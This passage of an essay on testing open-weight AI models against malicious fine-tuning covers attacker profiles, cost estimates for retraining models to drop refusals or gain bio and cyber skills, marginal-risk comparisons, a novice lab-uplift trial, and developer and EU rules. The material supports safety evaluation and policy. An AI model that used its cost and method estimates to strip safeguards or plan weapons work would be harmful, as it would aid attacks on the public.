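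Zhang gives two example profiles. One is a radicalised microbiology researcher who works alone for several months, with access to a university laboratory but less than $1,000. This person already knows most of the relevant facts, so Zhang suggests testing whether the model helps with planning, using testers with doctorates instead of second-year students. The other is a criminal gang of five with up to $1 million, who use AI well but know little about their targets. For them, evaluators should test whether the model can supply the missing knowledge. Evaluators who described both as "moderately capable" might use the same test for both.

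The tiers can be hard to apply, even for Zhang. Zhang puts the researcher in the second technical tier, which is for people who run their own models, but describes someone with little experience beyond ordinary chatbots. The fourth tier covers everyone who can change a model's weights, from someone following a LoRA tutorial to a team that can pretrain a model.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, separate these groups better. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. They divide attackers into four types:

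- Ordinary users don't change the weights and rely on tools and tricks that others have published.
- Skilled developers can fine-tune a model with LoRA on a single server.
- Professional teams can retrain all of a model's weights and build agents around it.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data and computing power comparable to the developer's own.

Tse and colleagues, like METR in its example of a biology start-up, point out that less skilled attackers can download a model that a more capable group has retrained. Both of Zhang's example attackers would depend on this, because neither reaches the technical tier needed to retrain a model. Evaluators worried about novices should therefore base the training budget on the most capable group likely to publish its retrained model.

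### Novices, moderately resourced teams and state programmes

Zhang also collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve AI developers' safety policies, as they stood on 21 April 2026. For biological and chemical weapons, many of the policies describe an attacker with little training. OpenAI refers to novices with "a basic relevant technical background", Amazon to "a non-subject matter expert", and Anthropic to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree.

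Some developers also name stronger attackers. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic gives the example of "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Meta includes well-resourced groups of highly skilled people. Zhang recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic said it couldn't confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

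Few of the policies give any numbers. One that does is from Magic, a company that builds AI for programming. For cyberattacks, it describes a talented computer science undergraduate who takes three months and spends $1 million on computing, but it gives no budget for training data. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker for either weapons or hacking. Zhang also points out that major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have published little about the attackers they assume, although anyone can retrain their models.

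Terms like "moderately resourced" allow very different conclusions, because a developer could apply them to a team with $50,000 or one with $5 million. At $100 an hour, the first team could pay for 500 hours of expert time and the second for 50,000. If each worked example takes an hour, the richer team could teach a model many skills that the poorer one couldn't.

### The attacker OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss

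Wallace and colleagues were more specific than most of these policies. They assumed a skilled attacker with perhaps seven figures to spend on computing, but without the means to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. This attacker fits Zhang's fourth technical tier and the $1 million to $10 million money tier. Wallace and colleagues don't specify the attacker's staff, time or data budget.

Zhang cites Wallace and colleagues' work as the example of large-scale malicious fine-tuning in that budget tier. But Wallace and colleagues only assumed that an attacker could spend seven figures, and they don't report how much they spent themselves. The work's place in that tier is therefore not evidence that an attacker would need at least $1 million.

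OpenAI's team probably had better training methods than this attacker would have, but it may have had less data. It used the company's best internal reinforcement learning methods and the same training software as for its own reasoning models, which few outsiders could match. Wallace and colleagues call their training data "still relatively small-scale" and say that it covers the relevant skills incompletely. An attacker with over $1 million for computing might well find another $300,000 for data, which would pay for 3,000 hours of expert time. The study is therefore better evidence of what good training methods can do with limited data than of what this attacker could achieve with much more.

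### What an ordinary fine-tuning run costs

A seven-figure computing budget is far more than most fine-tuning needs. Suppose an attacker trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens, about as many as in O'Brien and colleagues' longest runs. At six operations per parameter per token, this takes

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (3 \times 10^{8}) = 1.26 \times 10^{20}$$

operations. A chip that does $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second would need

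$$\frac{1.26 \times 10^{20}}{4 \times 10^{14}} = 315{,}000 \text{ seconds},$$

or about 88 hours. A server with eight of these chips could finish the run overnight.

Nvidia's H100 chip can sustain roughly that speed. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100's rental price at $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026, so one run would cost about $258. Other rates are higher. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave a median advertised rate of $3.53 in mid-October, and Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that the cloud company Nebius charges $4.50. Even at Nebius's price, one run would cost under $400 and a hundred runs about $39,000.

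Almost any attacker could afford this, so evaluators learn little about who could do the training by setting a limit on computing power. (Laws that rely on such limits have the same difficulty.) The cost of the data varies much more:

| What the attacker needs | Cost |
|---|---:|
| Computing for one run | $258 |
| 300 million tokens of public web pages | Close to zero |
| 300 million tokens from an AI model at $50 per million | $15,000 |
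| 300,000 expert-written examples of 1,000 tokens each, at $100 each | $30 million |

The $15,000 option works only if the AI model will write the text and most of it is correct. An attacker who needs just 500 expert examples would pay $50,000 for them, still far more than the computing costs.

A lack of expertise can also be a bigger obstacle than the cost of computing. A group that can't judge whether the finished model gives good advice might spend very little on training and never find out that the training had failed.

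### Long reinforcement learning runs

Reinforcement learning can cost much more because the model has to generate its own attempts. Suppose the same 70-billion-parameter model trains for 1,000 steps, with 5,000 attempts per step and 20,000 tokens per attempt, for a total of 100 billion tokens. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, compared with six for training on it, but chips usually generate text much less efficiently than they train. The figures in the table are based on generating text at a tenth of the training speed and on the price of $2.95 an hour.

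| Stage | Operations | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Generating the attempts | $1.4 \times 10^{22}$ | 97,000 | $287,000 |
| Training on them | $4.2 \times 10^{22}$ | 29,000 | $86,000 |
| Total | $5.6 \times 10^{22}$ | 126,000 | $373,000 |

This is over 1,400 times the cost of the supervised run, and three such runs would cost more than $1 million. The numbers are invented, and shorter or fewer attempts would cost proportionally less, but the example illustrates why a seven-figure budget is reasonable for an attacker who relies on long reinforcement learning runs.

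One eight-chip server would take almost two years to finish the run. To finish in two weeks, the attacker would need nearly 400 chips and people who could keep them all working together. The attacker would also need a program that could check five million attempts.

Money still helps an attacker after training. Zhang cites research by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models succeeded more often at hacking tasks when they could use more tokens. Evaluators who give a model a small token allowance could therefore underestimate what a well-funded attacker would get from it.

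### Do the largest models keep small attackers out?

Tse and colleagues argue that fine-tuning and running the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced attackers. Z.AI has an interest in this conclusion because it releases such models.

The claim is more convincing for expertise than for money. Training a model with a trillion parameters, all used for every token, on 300 million tokens would still cost only about $3,700. But at two bytes per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of 25 H100s, and training them all would require far more. A novice would struggle to spread a model across that many chips.

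This protection mostly disappears once a more capable group publishes a retrained version. With its weights compressed to four bits each, the model fits on one eight-chip server, which rents for about $24 an hour. Forty hours would cost less than $1,000, which is in Zhang's lowest money tier.

### Three attackers and three tests

The next table lists budgets that an evaluator could assume for each of the three kinds of attacker in a biology test. The figures are illustrative but fall within Zhang's tiers.

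| | Novices | Expert-backed team | State programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $50,000 | $2 million | $100 million |
| People | Three, with no training in biology or AI | Twelve, including biologists and AI engineers | Several hundred, with their own laboratories |
| Data | Public data and text from other AI models | The same, plus about 9,000 expert-written examples | The same, plus unpublished experimental results |
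| Test | Non-experts retrain a copy that no longer refuses requests, using public tools and a coding agent | Specialists fine-tune the model on new expert data and carry out long reinforcement learning runs | Specialists also restore filtered text through further pretraining and add new laboratory data |

The expert-backed team could spend about $1.1 million on three long reinforcement learning runs and the remaining $900,000 on 9,000 examples. This team resembles the attacker OpenAI assumed but has an explicit data budget.

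Evaluators don't always need to run all three tests. If non-experts can bring a model to the danger threshold for $50,000, the developer already knows that both novices and stronger attackers are a risk. If a team of specialists has seriously tried to reach the threshold and failed, novices probably can't reach it either, provided the specialists also tried the cheap methods that novices would use.

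The test for a state programme is unlikely to meet Redwood Research's condition that the testers be at least as capable as the attackers. Few AI companies could match a state's laboratories and biologists for several years, so a low score would be weak evidence that a state could not do better. However, a programme with $100 million might be able to train a capable model of its own, and an open-weight model would then give it less of an advantage.

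### A margin for better methods

Because training methods keep improving after a model's release, evaluators should test with a larger budget than today's attackers have. If the cost of teaching a skill halves every $h$ months and the model stays useful to attackers for $T$ months, evaluators should multiply the budget by

$$2^{T/h}.$$

With $h = 8$ and $T = 24$, the factor is 8. To represent novices with $50,000, evaluators would spend $400,000.

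The value of $h$ is mostly a guess, partly because chips don't reliably get cheaper to rent. Nebius, for example, raised its H100 price by about 17% in October 2026. Better training examples could matter more than chip prices, and their effect might be sudden. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, training on 817 well-chosen maths problems improved a model more than training on 100,000 others. A similar discovery could let an attacker use up an eightfold margin at once.

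The margin should also apply to whatever limits the attacker most. For the expert-backed team, this is probably the data, so an eightfold margin would raise the number of examples from 9,000 to 72,000. A developer might not be able to produce that many, but could estimate their effect from smaller runs. If each doubling of the data raises the score by 3 percentage points, an eightfold increase would raise it by about 9. A model that scores 40% with today's budget might then reach 49%, just below a threshold of 50%. This estimate could be badly wrong if the skill improves slowly at first and then suddenly.

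The value of $T$ depends on how soon attackers can download something better. Capable open-weight models come out every few months, so a developer might argue that its own model will be obsolete within a year and needs only a small margin. But if every developer reasons this way, each release can look nearly harmless while the models available to attackers become steadily more dangerous. Wallace and colleagues warn about this gradual increase and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. Tse and colleagues recommend regularly reviewing how much the danger has grown over successive releases.

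### When agents supply the expertise

AI agents could change who can retrain a model, as well as how much it costs. GovAI's engineer, who had no background in biology, used a coding agent to retrain a DNA model for about $760. If a later agent let someone with no background in AI do the same, a novice could move from Zhang's first technical tier to the fourth. The agent might cost very little, since Zhang lists subscriptions to Anthropic's models at $20 and $100 a month. Zhang suggests varying one attribute at a time, but this becomes less realistic if a small amount of money can replace technical skill.

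Evaluators could use a harmless subject to test how well an AI agent substitutes for technical expertise. They could ask novices with an agent to retrain a model to find faults in bread recipes, then compare their results and costs with those of experienced AI engineers. If the two groups did about equally well, evaluators should stop counting a lack of technical skill as a barrier. They would have to repeat the experiment as agents improved. They should also include open-weight agents with their refusals removed, because attackers could choose agents that won't refuse.

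Tse and colleagues recommend testing a model again after any important change to its training, tools or abilities as an agent. For an open-weight model, improvements in other companies' agents are also a reason to retest. Tse and colleagues also want developers to treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, but leave the size of the difference to judgement. The budget margin is one way to set it. In the example where an eightfold margin was worth 9 points, the developer of an open-weight model would add safeguards or delay the release at 41% instead of 50%.

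## Does such a test measure the model or the attacker?

The eightfold margin in the last example raised a model's expected score by 9 points without any change to the model. Better data or a more experienced team could do the same. One objection to the whole approach is that a high score may reflect a good team of evaluators more than a dangerous model, because the score after fine-tuning also depends on the data, the computing power and the trainer's skill.

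The problem gets worse as the budget grows. With enough data and computing power, almost any capable model will reach the threshold. A threshold that every model reaches doesn't help a developer decide which ones to release. Hossain and colleagues came close to this result when they tested refusals: at least one of their attacks worked well on every model they tested.

### Keeping the attacker the same

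An expert with good tools might open a lock in two minutes, while a beginner needs an hour, so the time depends on the person as well as the lock. A buyer can still compare two locks if the same person tries both with the same tools. Evaluators can likewise compare models by keeping the attacker's data, computing power and skill fixed and changing only the model. Any difference between the scores then comes from the models, apart from chance.

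Ye and colleagues trained an older and a newer Qwen model on the same 817 maths problems. The newer one did much better, and the trainers' skill can't explain the difference because it was the same in both cases.

A test holds the attacker constant by giving each model the same budget, including equal effort to find good settings. Using identical settings can be unfair, because settings that suit one model may damage another. Equal effort is hard to achieve when a company compares its own model with a rival's, because its engineers know their own model much better.

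Evaluators can also learn from keeping the model the same and varying the attacker. Lee and colleagues did this when they tested AI agents on biological software, giving them prompts with progressively more biological detail to simulate more knowledgeable users. The extra detail helped on some tasks but not on others, and many models did worse with it on one protein-design task. A more knowledgeable attacker therefore may not always get a higher score.

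### Three models and two attackers

Suppose evaluators test three hypothetical models, P, Q and R, against two attackers. A small group can obtain 500 training examples, and an expert-backed team can obtain 8,000. The danger threshold is a score of 50%, and each doubling of the data adds a fixed number of points to a model's score.

| Model | Small group (500 examples) | Expert-backed team (8,000 examples) | Points per doubling |
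|---|---:|---:|---:|
| P | 47% | 55% | 2 |
| Q | 41% | 61% | 5 |
| R | 30% | 38% | 2 |

R comes last for both attackers. It starts behind the other two and never improves faster than either, so more data won't change its place. P and Q swap places because Q starts lower but learns faster, and both score 51% at 2,000 examples. A ranking is stable when the models' learning curves don't cross between the budgets evaluators care about, which they can check only by testing at more than one budget.

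Something similar happened with O'Brien and colleagues' safeguards, where circuit breaking matched filtering only until somebody retrained the models.

The table also helps with the worry about large budgets. With 512,000 examples, or ten doublings from 500, P would score 67%, Q 91% and R 50%. All three would reach the threshold, so a report that gave only "pass" or "fail" would treat them as equally dangerous. A report of the cost would not. R needs all 512,000 examples to reach 50%, while P needs about 1,400 and Q about 1,700. (At a threshold of 60%, Q would be much cheaper to teach than P, so the threshold matters here too.)

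The objection is right about comparisons between companies that assume different attackers. Suppose one company trains Q on 8,000 examples and reports 61%, and another trains P on 500 and reports 47%. The difference of 14 points has two equally good breakdowns:

$$61 - 47 = (61 - 55) + (55 - 47) = 6 + 8,$$

$$61 - 47 = (41 - 47) + (61 - 41) = -6 + 20.$$

In each line, the first bracket compares the models at the same budget, and the second compares the budgets on the same model. Q is 6 points ahead of P in the first line and 6 points behind in the second. Nobody can say how much of the 14 points is due to the model, because the benefit of extra training depends on the model.

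### What a new model adds

Even a fair ranking doesn't settle whether to release a model, since attackers may already have something just as good. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging open-weight models by their marginal risk. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises their method in six steps:

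1. Specify the threat.
2. Analyse the risk that exists without open models.
3. Analyse the defences that exist without them.
4. Present evidence of the marginal risk from releasing the weights.
5. Analyse how hard it would be to defend against that extra risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded in 2024 that research on misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, was not enough to measure the marginal risk. They also found that some disagreements arose because studies covered different steps and made different assumptions.

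A fine-tuning test can supply part of the evidence for the fourth step. For an attacker $a$, the model's marginal contribution to the score is

$$\Delta_a = S(\text{new}, a) - \max_j S(j, a),$$

where $S(j, a)$ is the score that this attacker could reach with existing model $j$. If P is already public and Q is new, Q adds nothing for the small group, which does better with P. It adds 6 points for the expert-backed team. The same release can therefore be harmless with respect to one attacker and risky with respect to another.

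### How OpenAI compared gpt-oss with its rivals

In biology, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what an attacker might get from o3 with clever prompts. They also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a search product apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to estimate how much better an open-weight model might do with web browsing. They concluded that gpt-oss added little to the risk from existing models.

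Wallace and colleagues' comparison with other open-weight models was uneven because they didn't have the capacity to give all of them the same malicious fine-tuning. They measured the first score in the formula after training and most of the others before it.

Fine-tuning gpt-oss but not its rivals makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so it doesn't undermine the conclusion that the model added little. Suppose a new model scores 45% after fine-tuning and its best rival scores 42% without any. The new model appears to add 3 points, but it adds nothing if the same training would raise the rival to 48%. Wallace and colleagues similarly note that most of the differences in setup favoured gpt-oss, so a rival that still scored higher was probably more capable.

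An uneven comparison can therefore rule out added danger from a model, but can't prove it. If gpt-oss had finished 15 points ahead, OpenAI wouldn't have known whether the model was unusually dangerous or its rivals would have done as well with the same training.

Wallace and colleagues also compared the released gpt-oss, without browsing, with the other open-weight models. On most of the biology tests, another model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. This comparison is fairer, but it doesn't measure how easily each model can be taught. Wallace and colleagues themselves list ease of fine-tuning among the factors their scores might miss. The obvious improvement is to give the same malicious fine-tuning to at least the strongest of the other models, which would roughly double the amount of training.

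Closed models make a questionable baseline for an open release. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. Anyone could remove the safeguards from an open-weight model with the same score, so releasing it could add risk even though the comparison would show no increase. A fairer baseline is what attackers can get from the closed model with its safeguards on, including through any workarounds they are likely to find.

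### How small steps add up

Marginal risk has another weakness as a rule for releases, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose the best public model scores 35% after training by a fixed attacker. Developers agree to release a model only if it adds no more than 3 points. The number of releases before a public model reaches 50% is

$$\frac{50 - 35}{3} = 5.$$

If one model comes out every two months, this takes ten months. Every developer will have followed the rule, and none will have added more than 3 points.

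Measurement error makes the steps harder to see. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that some of their tests have confidence intervals several points wide. Five developers in a row could each truthfully report that their model was within the margin of error of the previous one, even though the total rose by 15 points.

Each developer would still have a reasonable argument for its own release. If the fifth developer held its model back, attackers could use the fourth developer's model, which scores only 3 points lower. But these small rises add up over several releases. One remedy is to keep the baseline at a fixed date, so that the fifth developer has to report a rise of 15 points. Another is to add an absolute limit.

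RAND's more recent tests of open-weight models suggest that the baseline has risen since OpenAI released gpt-oss. A developer that relies only on marginal risk can now justify releasing a much more capable model than OpenAI could have in August 2025.

### Does a higher score mean more help?

Comparing scores in this way assumes that a higher score means more help for an attacker. The most direct evidence on this in biology is a randomised trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Most of them work at Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology.

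Researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous content. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI beforehand, but the only laboratory instruction they received was safety training. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

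Three core tasks stood in for the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They used a type of virus that can't replicate by itself. The table combines Hong and colleagues' main result with the per-task figures from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
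| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed all three core tasks. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore couldn't rule out that AI cut the success rate by about three-quarters, or that it multiplied the rate by more than two and a half.

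Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers later combined the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is weak evidence of a modest benefit and better evidence against a very large one. People with AI also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

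By contrast, in the computer-based tests in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biology questions as novices without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Models working alone often did better still, so the novices weren't getting the models' best performance.

The user's skill also affects uplift in the laboratory. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), explains that such trials measure a model's capability combined with the participants' ability to use it. Four in ten participants with AI never uploaded an image, although images might have helped the models diagnose problems. Real attackers might learn to use the models better over a longer period, or use tools that others have built around them. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

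Other parts of the design made the work easier than a real attack would be. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project.

### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

If the novices failed mainly because they lacked manual skill, teaching the models more biology would have helped them little, but if bad advice from the models was the cause, better models might have made a large difference. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint SecureBio and RAND analysis, used participants' notebooks and conversations with the models to investigate why they failed.

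They focused on the DNA assembly task, which required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA before doing any laboratory work. This choice needs only information and reasoning, so a model could in principle get it right. The original study recorded 56 of the 77 people with AI as having requested the correct materials. But many had requested several pieces, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones.

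| Stage reached | People with AI |
|---|---:|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

By the original count, 12 of the 56 people who had the right materials succeeded (21%). The new count is 12 of 29 (41%), so manual skill was probably a smaller obstacle than it had seemed. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12.

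That estimate is probably too high. People who chose the right DNA may also have been more careful at the bench, and Rodriguez and colleagues say it's impossible to know whether the others would have failed anyway. DNA assembly was also just one of the three core tasks. Still, the analysis weakens the argument that better advice wouldn't have helped. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several mistakes the mid-2025 models made, and handle badly written prompts better.

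Three SecureBio scientists and their colleagues go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), arguing that the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so people shouldn't rely on inexperience for protection. The trial gives this some support, since more than half of the novices without AI grew cells, a task that Hong and colleagues had expected to depend heavily on hands-on experience. But about 94% of the participants did not complete the core tasks, so inexperience was still a considerable obstacle over eight weeks.

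### Testing a taught skill in the laboratory

The trial doesn't show how much a taught skill would help a novice, because the researchers used mid-2025 models without any hazardous fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's score on protocol troubleshooting from 10% to 60%. Novices who use it might do much better in the laboratory, or they might get stuck on problems the model can't help with.

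A trial could measure how much fine-tuning a model helps people do a harmless lab task. One group would use only the internet, a second would also have the original model, and a third would have the fine-tuned model instead of the original. Comparing the second and third groups would show the effect of the fine-tuning. If the fine-tuned model scored far higher on questions but its users did no better in the lab, evaluators would have reason to give that score less weight.

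Such a trial would need many more people than Hong and colleagues' study if success were equally rare. By a standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% requires about 250 people in each group, and their study had 76 and 77. Easier tasks would reduce the number needed but would resemble an attack less closely.

Even a large improvement in laboratory skill wouldn't increase the risk of an attack by the same factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a future finding of fivefold uplift with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is only a judgement, but the difference makes sense because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to release the agent.

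Hong and colleagues' trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, and took a team of four more than a year. The METR author proposes running trials about twice a year and relying on quicker tests in between. This could work for closed models, but the author warns that it fails for irreversible releases. The developer of an open-weight model would need the results before publishing the weights.

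## What do developers' policies and current laws require?

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer needs to find out what others could train the model to do. Its own safety policy and the law determine whether it is required to. A complete rule would specify whether the developer must test for skills that outsiders could teach the model, what budget the test should assume, and who is responsible if someone later adds a dangerous skill. Most existing rules do not specify the budget.

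### Anthropic's one per cent rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023 sorted models into safety levels, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. A model reached the third level, ASL-3, if it could do certain dangerous things immediately or after further work costing less than 1% of its total training cost. That work could include fine-tuning as well as better prompts and tools, so skills the model had to be taught could also count.

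Take a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters whose developer used $10^{26}$ operations to train it. At the rates used earlier (400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, at $2.95 per chip-hour), the computing would cost

$$\frac{10^{26}}{4 \times 10^{14} \times 3{,}600} \times 2.95 \approx 205 \text{ million dollars}.$$

One per cent of that is about $2 million, enough for over 500 supervised fine-tuning runs of 300 million tokens each. It would also pay for 9,000 expert-written examples at $100 each, but not for 500,000 examples.

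The problem with this rule is that it bases the budget on what the developer spent, which doesn't determine what an attacker can spend. The limit would be $100,000 for a model that cost $10 million to train and $10 million for one that cost $1 billion. Still, the figure was specific enough for an outsider to dispute.

The October 2024 version of the policy replaced the percentage with a requirement that evaluators consider what a realistic attacker could do with resources such as fine-tuning and expert prompting, and assume that someone might steal the weights. At a minimum, they had to fine-tune the model enough to reduce refusals and improve its use of tools. The policy also called for a new assessment once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had built up. By April 2026, when Zhang reviewed the companies' policies, Anthropic was describing potential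 attackers by their education and resources.

### What other companies have committed to

Zhang describes these policies as "nested if-then commitments", in which a company commits to certain precautions if a model's capabilities cross a threshold. The policies became common after a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Zhang adds that their effectiveness is largely untested and that nobody knows whether companies would keep to them under pressure.

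The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says evaluators should approximate what the assumed attacker could get out of the model, and adjust their methods to the access outsiders will have. It gives the example of fine-tuning the model if OpenAI is going to release the weights. This is close to the argument that taught skills count toward a model's risk when attackers can do the teaching, but the framework doesn't specify how much fine-tuning is enough.

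OpenAI followed this approach with gpt-oss, but according to METR, the malicious fine-tuning covered only two of the three categories of danger that the framework tracks: biological and chemical weapons, and cybersecurity. The third category is AI self-improvement.

Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, allowed more for progress after a test. The company aimed to retest its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Under the February 2025 version, evaluators would try to give models tools and other additions, so that the tests covered the systems people were likely to build from them. Neither version specified what budget to assume for an outside attacker.

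Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, covered the attacker's situation more explicitly. Evaluators were to prepare the model with tools that a particular attacker might use to improve it, and could consider the attacker's money and access to laboratories. The main question was whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. This test measures marginal risk, so a skill that someone could teach a rival model just as easily might not count against Meta's model.

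The policy gave outsiders little evidence about Meta's tests. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment against the framework. The framework didn't commit the company to publishing one. They also note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

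### Closed models that customers can retrain

A policy that requires fine-tuning tests only for open-weight models would not cover closed models that customers retrain. In November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), OpenAI sold supervised fine-tuning for three versions of GPT-4.1 and reinforcement learning for o4-mini. Google sold supervised fine-tuning for several Gemini models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with safety measures in place.

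Google had also released the weights of its weaker Gemma models, and Meta had released those of Llama 4 Maverick. The Future of Life Institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards in either. Evaluators of a fine-tuning service should find out what a customer could teach the model before the company noticed, while tests of open weights should assume that nobody will interrupt the training.

### The European rules on testing

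Unlike a voluntary policy, the European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on providers of general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025. The most demanding duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. According to Tse and colleagues, the provider of such a model must evaluate it, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, even if the weights are published.

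The EU AI Act doesn't specify how hard evaluators should try to teach a model something dangerous. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025 to help companies comply, is more specific. For misuse risks, companies that sign it agree to match their elicitation to what realistic misusers could manage. The code acknowledges that some misusers won't be able to get a model's full performance. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show in another way that it meets its legal duties.

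Unlike Anthropic's 2023 policy, the code therefore ties the budget to the attacker, but it doesn't specify a sum of money or amount of data, so a company could justify a very light test by assuming that its attackers are novices working alone. That would be a mistake for an open-weight model, since novices don't have to do the training themselves.

The code also requires a safety margin for changes after the assessment, such as improvements in capability, but doesn't specify how large the margin should be. An evaluator could use this requirement to justify testing with several times the budget of today's attackers.

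RAND's *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* explains that EU law also limits what the regulator can demand, because it must keep its actions proportionate to their objectives. A supervised fine-tuning run on the trillion-parameter model would cost about $3,700 in computing, which is trivial for a company that spent $205 million training it. Requiring every provider to pay experts $30 million to write training examples would be harder to justify. An expensive test is easiest to justify when a model has come close to the danger threshold in cheaper ones.

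### When the person who retrains a model becomes responsible

In METR's example, a biology start-up retrains a model for drug research and publishes the result. This raises the question of who is responsible for a skill the original developer never taught. According to Tse and colleagues' summary of the European rules, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Taken literally, the rule could cover a start-up that teaches a model a hazardous skill, however little the training costs.

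The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use computing power as an indicative criterion for whether a modification to a model is significant. Under this criterion, whoever modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing power that went into the original model. Their duties then cover only the modification. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications at the time were likely to reach the threshold, and described the rule as forward-looking.

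California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, also had a threshold for fine-tuning. Anyone who fine-tuned a model covered by the bill using at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model.

The table compares these thresholds with two training runs on the trillion-parameter model. The supervised run uses 300 million tokens. The reinforcement learning run has the same design as the long one described earlier, with 100 billion tokens of attempts.

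| Run or threshold | Operations | Share of original training | Computing cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Supervised fine-tuning run | $1.8 \times 10^{21}$ | 0.0018% | $3,700 |
| Long reinforcement learning run | $8 \times 10^{23}$ | 0.8% | $5.3 million |
| SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold | $3 \times 10^{25}$ | 30% | $61 million |
| The Commission's one-third threshold | $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ | 33% | $68 million |

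The start-up would have to repeat the supervised run about 18,500 times to reach the Commission's threshold, which is more than 40 times the size of even the long reinforcement learning run. A modifier who doesn't know how much computing went into the original model can use a lower threshold, which is one-third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk. That is still about four times the size of the long run.

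The reinforcement learning run also shows that it matters whether a budget is measured in operations or cost. The run uses less than 1% as many operations as the original training but costs about 2.6% as much, because generating text uses the chips inefficiently. It would therefore have exceeded the budget in Anthropic's 2023 policy, which was a share of the cost.

A threshold set as a fraction of the original training compute is higher for larger models. Someone could use $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations to modify this model without becoming a provider, even though that is three times the amount at which the Act presumes that a new model has systemic risk.

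The Commission set the threshold high because a lower one might impose the duties of an AI company on hobbyists who adapt a model to write recipes. A threshold low enough to cover the $3,700 run would also cover any harmless project of the same size. Training a model on 300 million tokens of virology takes as many operations as training it on 300 million tokens of Finnish, so no threshold based on operations would single out the dangerous runs.

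### What SB 1047 did with small runs

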